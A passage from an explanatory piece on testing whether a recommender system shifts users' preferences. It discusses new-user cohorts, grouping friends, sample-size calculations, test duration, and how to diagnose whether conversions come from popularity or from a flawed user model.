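The gap between ordinary and path-specific training is the change the incentive caused, which was 40 points in the first version and none in the second. The gap between the path-specific recommender and the default is the change that remains. The random feed indicates how easily tastes change when nobody is trying to change them, but a recommender can change them less. In the first version, the random feed converts 27 percent of users and the path-specific recommender converts none.

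The test should use new users where possible. Existing users may keep following accounts that an algorithm led them to, as people did on X. A test that only moved them to a feed designed to change preferences less could therefore show no difference and miss an effect that had already happened.

The test should put friends in the same group. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, people absorb their friends' opinions even when they don't click on anything themselves. The opinions of a user with the default feed may therefore change because her friends have the ordinary feed, which would make the test understate the difference between the two feeds' effects.

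The number of users a test needs depends on the smallest shift worth finding. An 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.12 standard deviations requires about 1,100 people per feed, by the usual formula for comparing two averages. A shift of 0.03 requires about 17,400, which is difficult for outside researchers but easy for a large platform. Averages can also hide a serious effect on a few people. If 2 percent of users move by a whole standard deviation and nobody else moves, the average changes by only 0.02 standard deviations. The operator should also look at the users who changed most, and at groups chosen in advance.

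The test also has to last long enough for small side effects to add up. In the earlier example of mild, sharp and extreme posts, the recommender showed its first extreme post after 38 others. A test that stopped at 30 posts and measured only what the feed had shown would have missed the problem. After those 30 posts, the user's probability of clicking an extreme post had risen from 0.20 to 0.44, which test posts would have detected.

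If the path-specific recommender changes preferences as much as the ordinary one does, the posts may be popular in their own right, as in the second version of the panda example, or the user model may be attributing clicks to them that come from changed preferences. The operator can distinguish these cases by checking how often newcomers click the first posts they see. If newcomers click pandas 55 percent of the time and cats 50 percent, pandas are popular in their own right and the conversions are a side effect, which a penalty could reduce. If newcomers click pandas only 40 percent of the time and the recommender still shows five of them, the operator has to correct the user model first.
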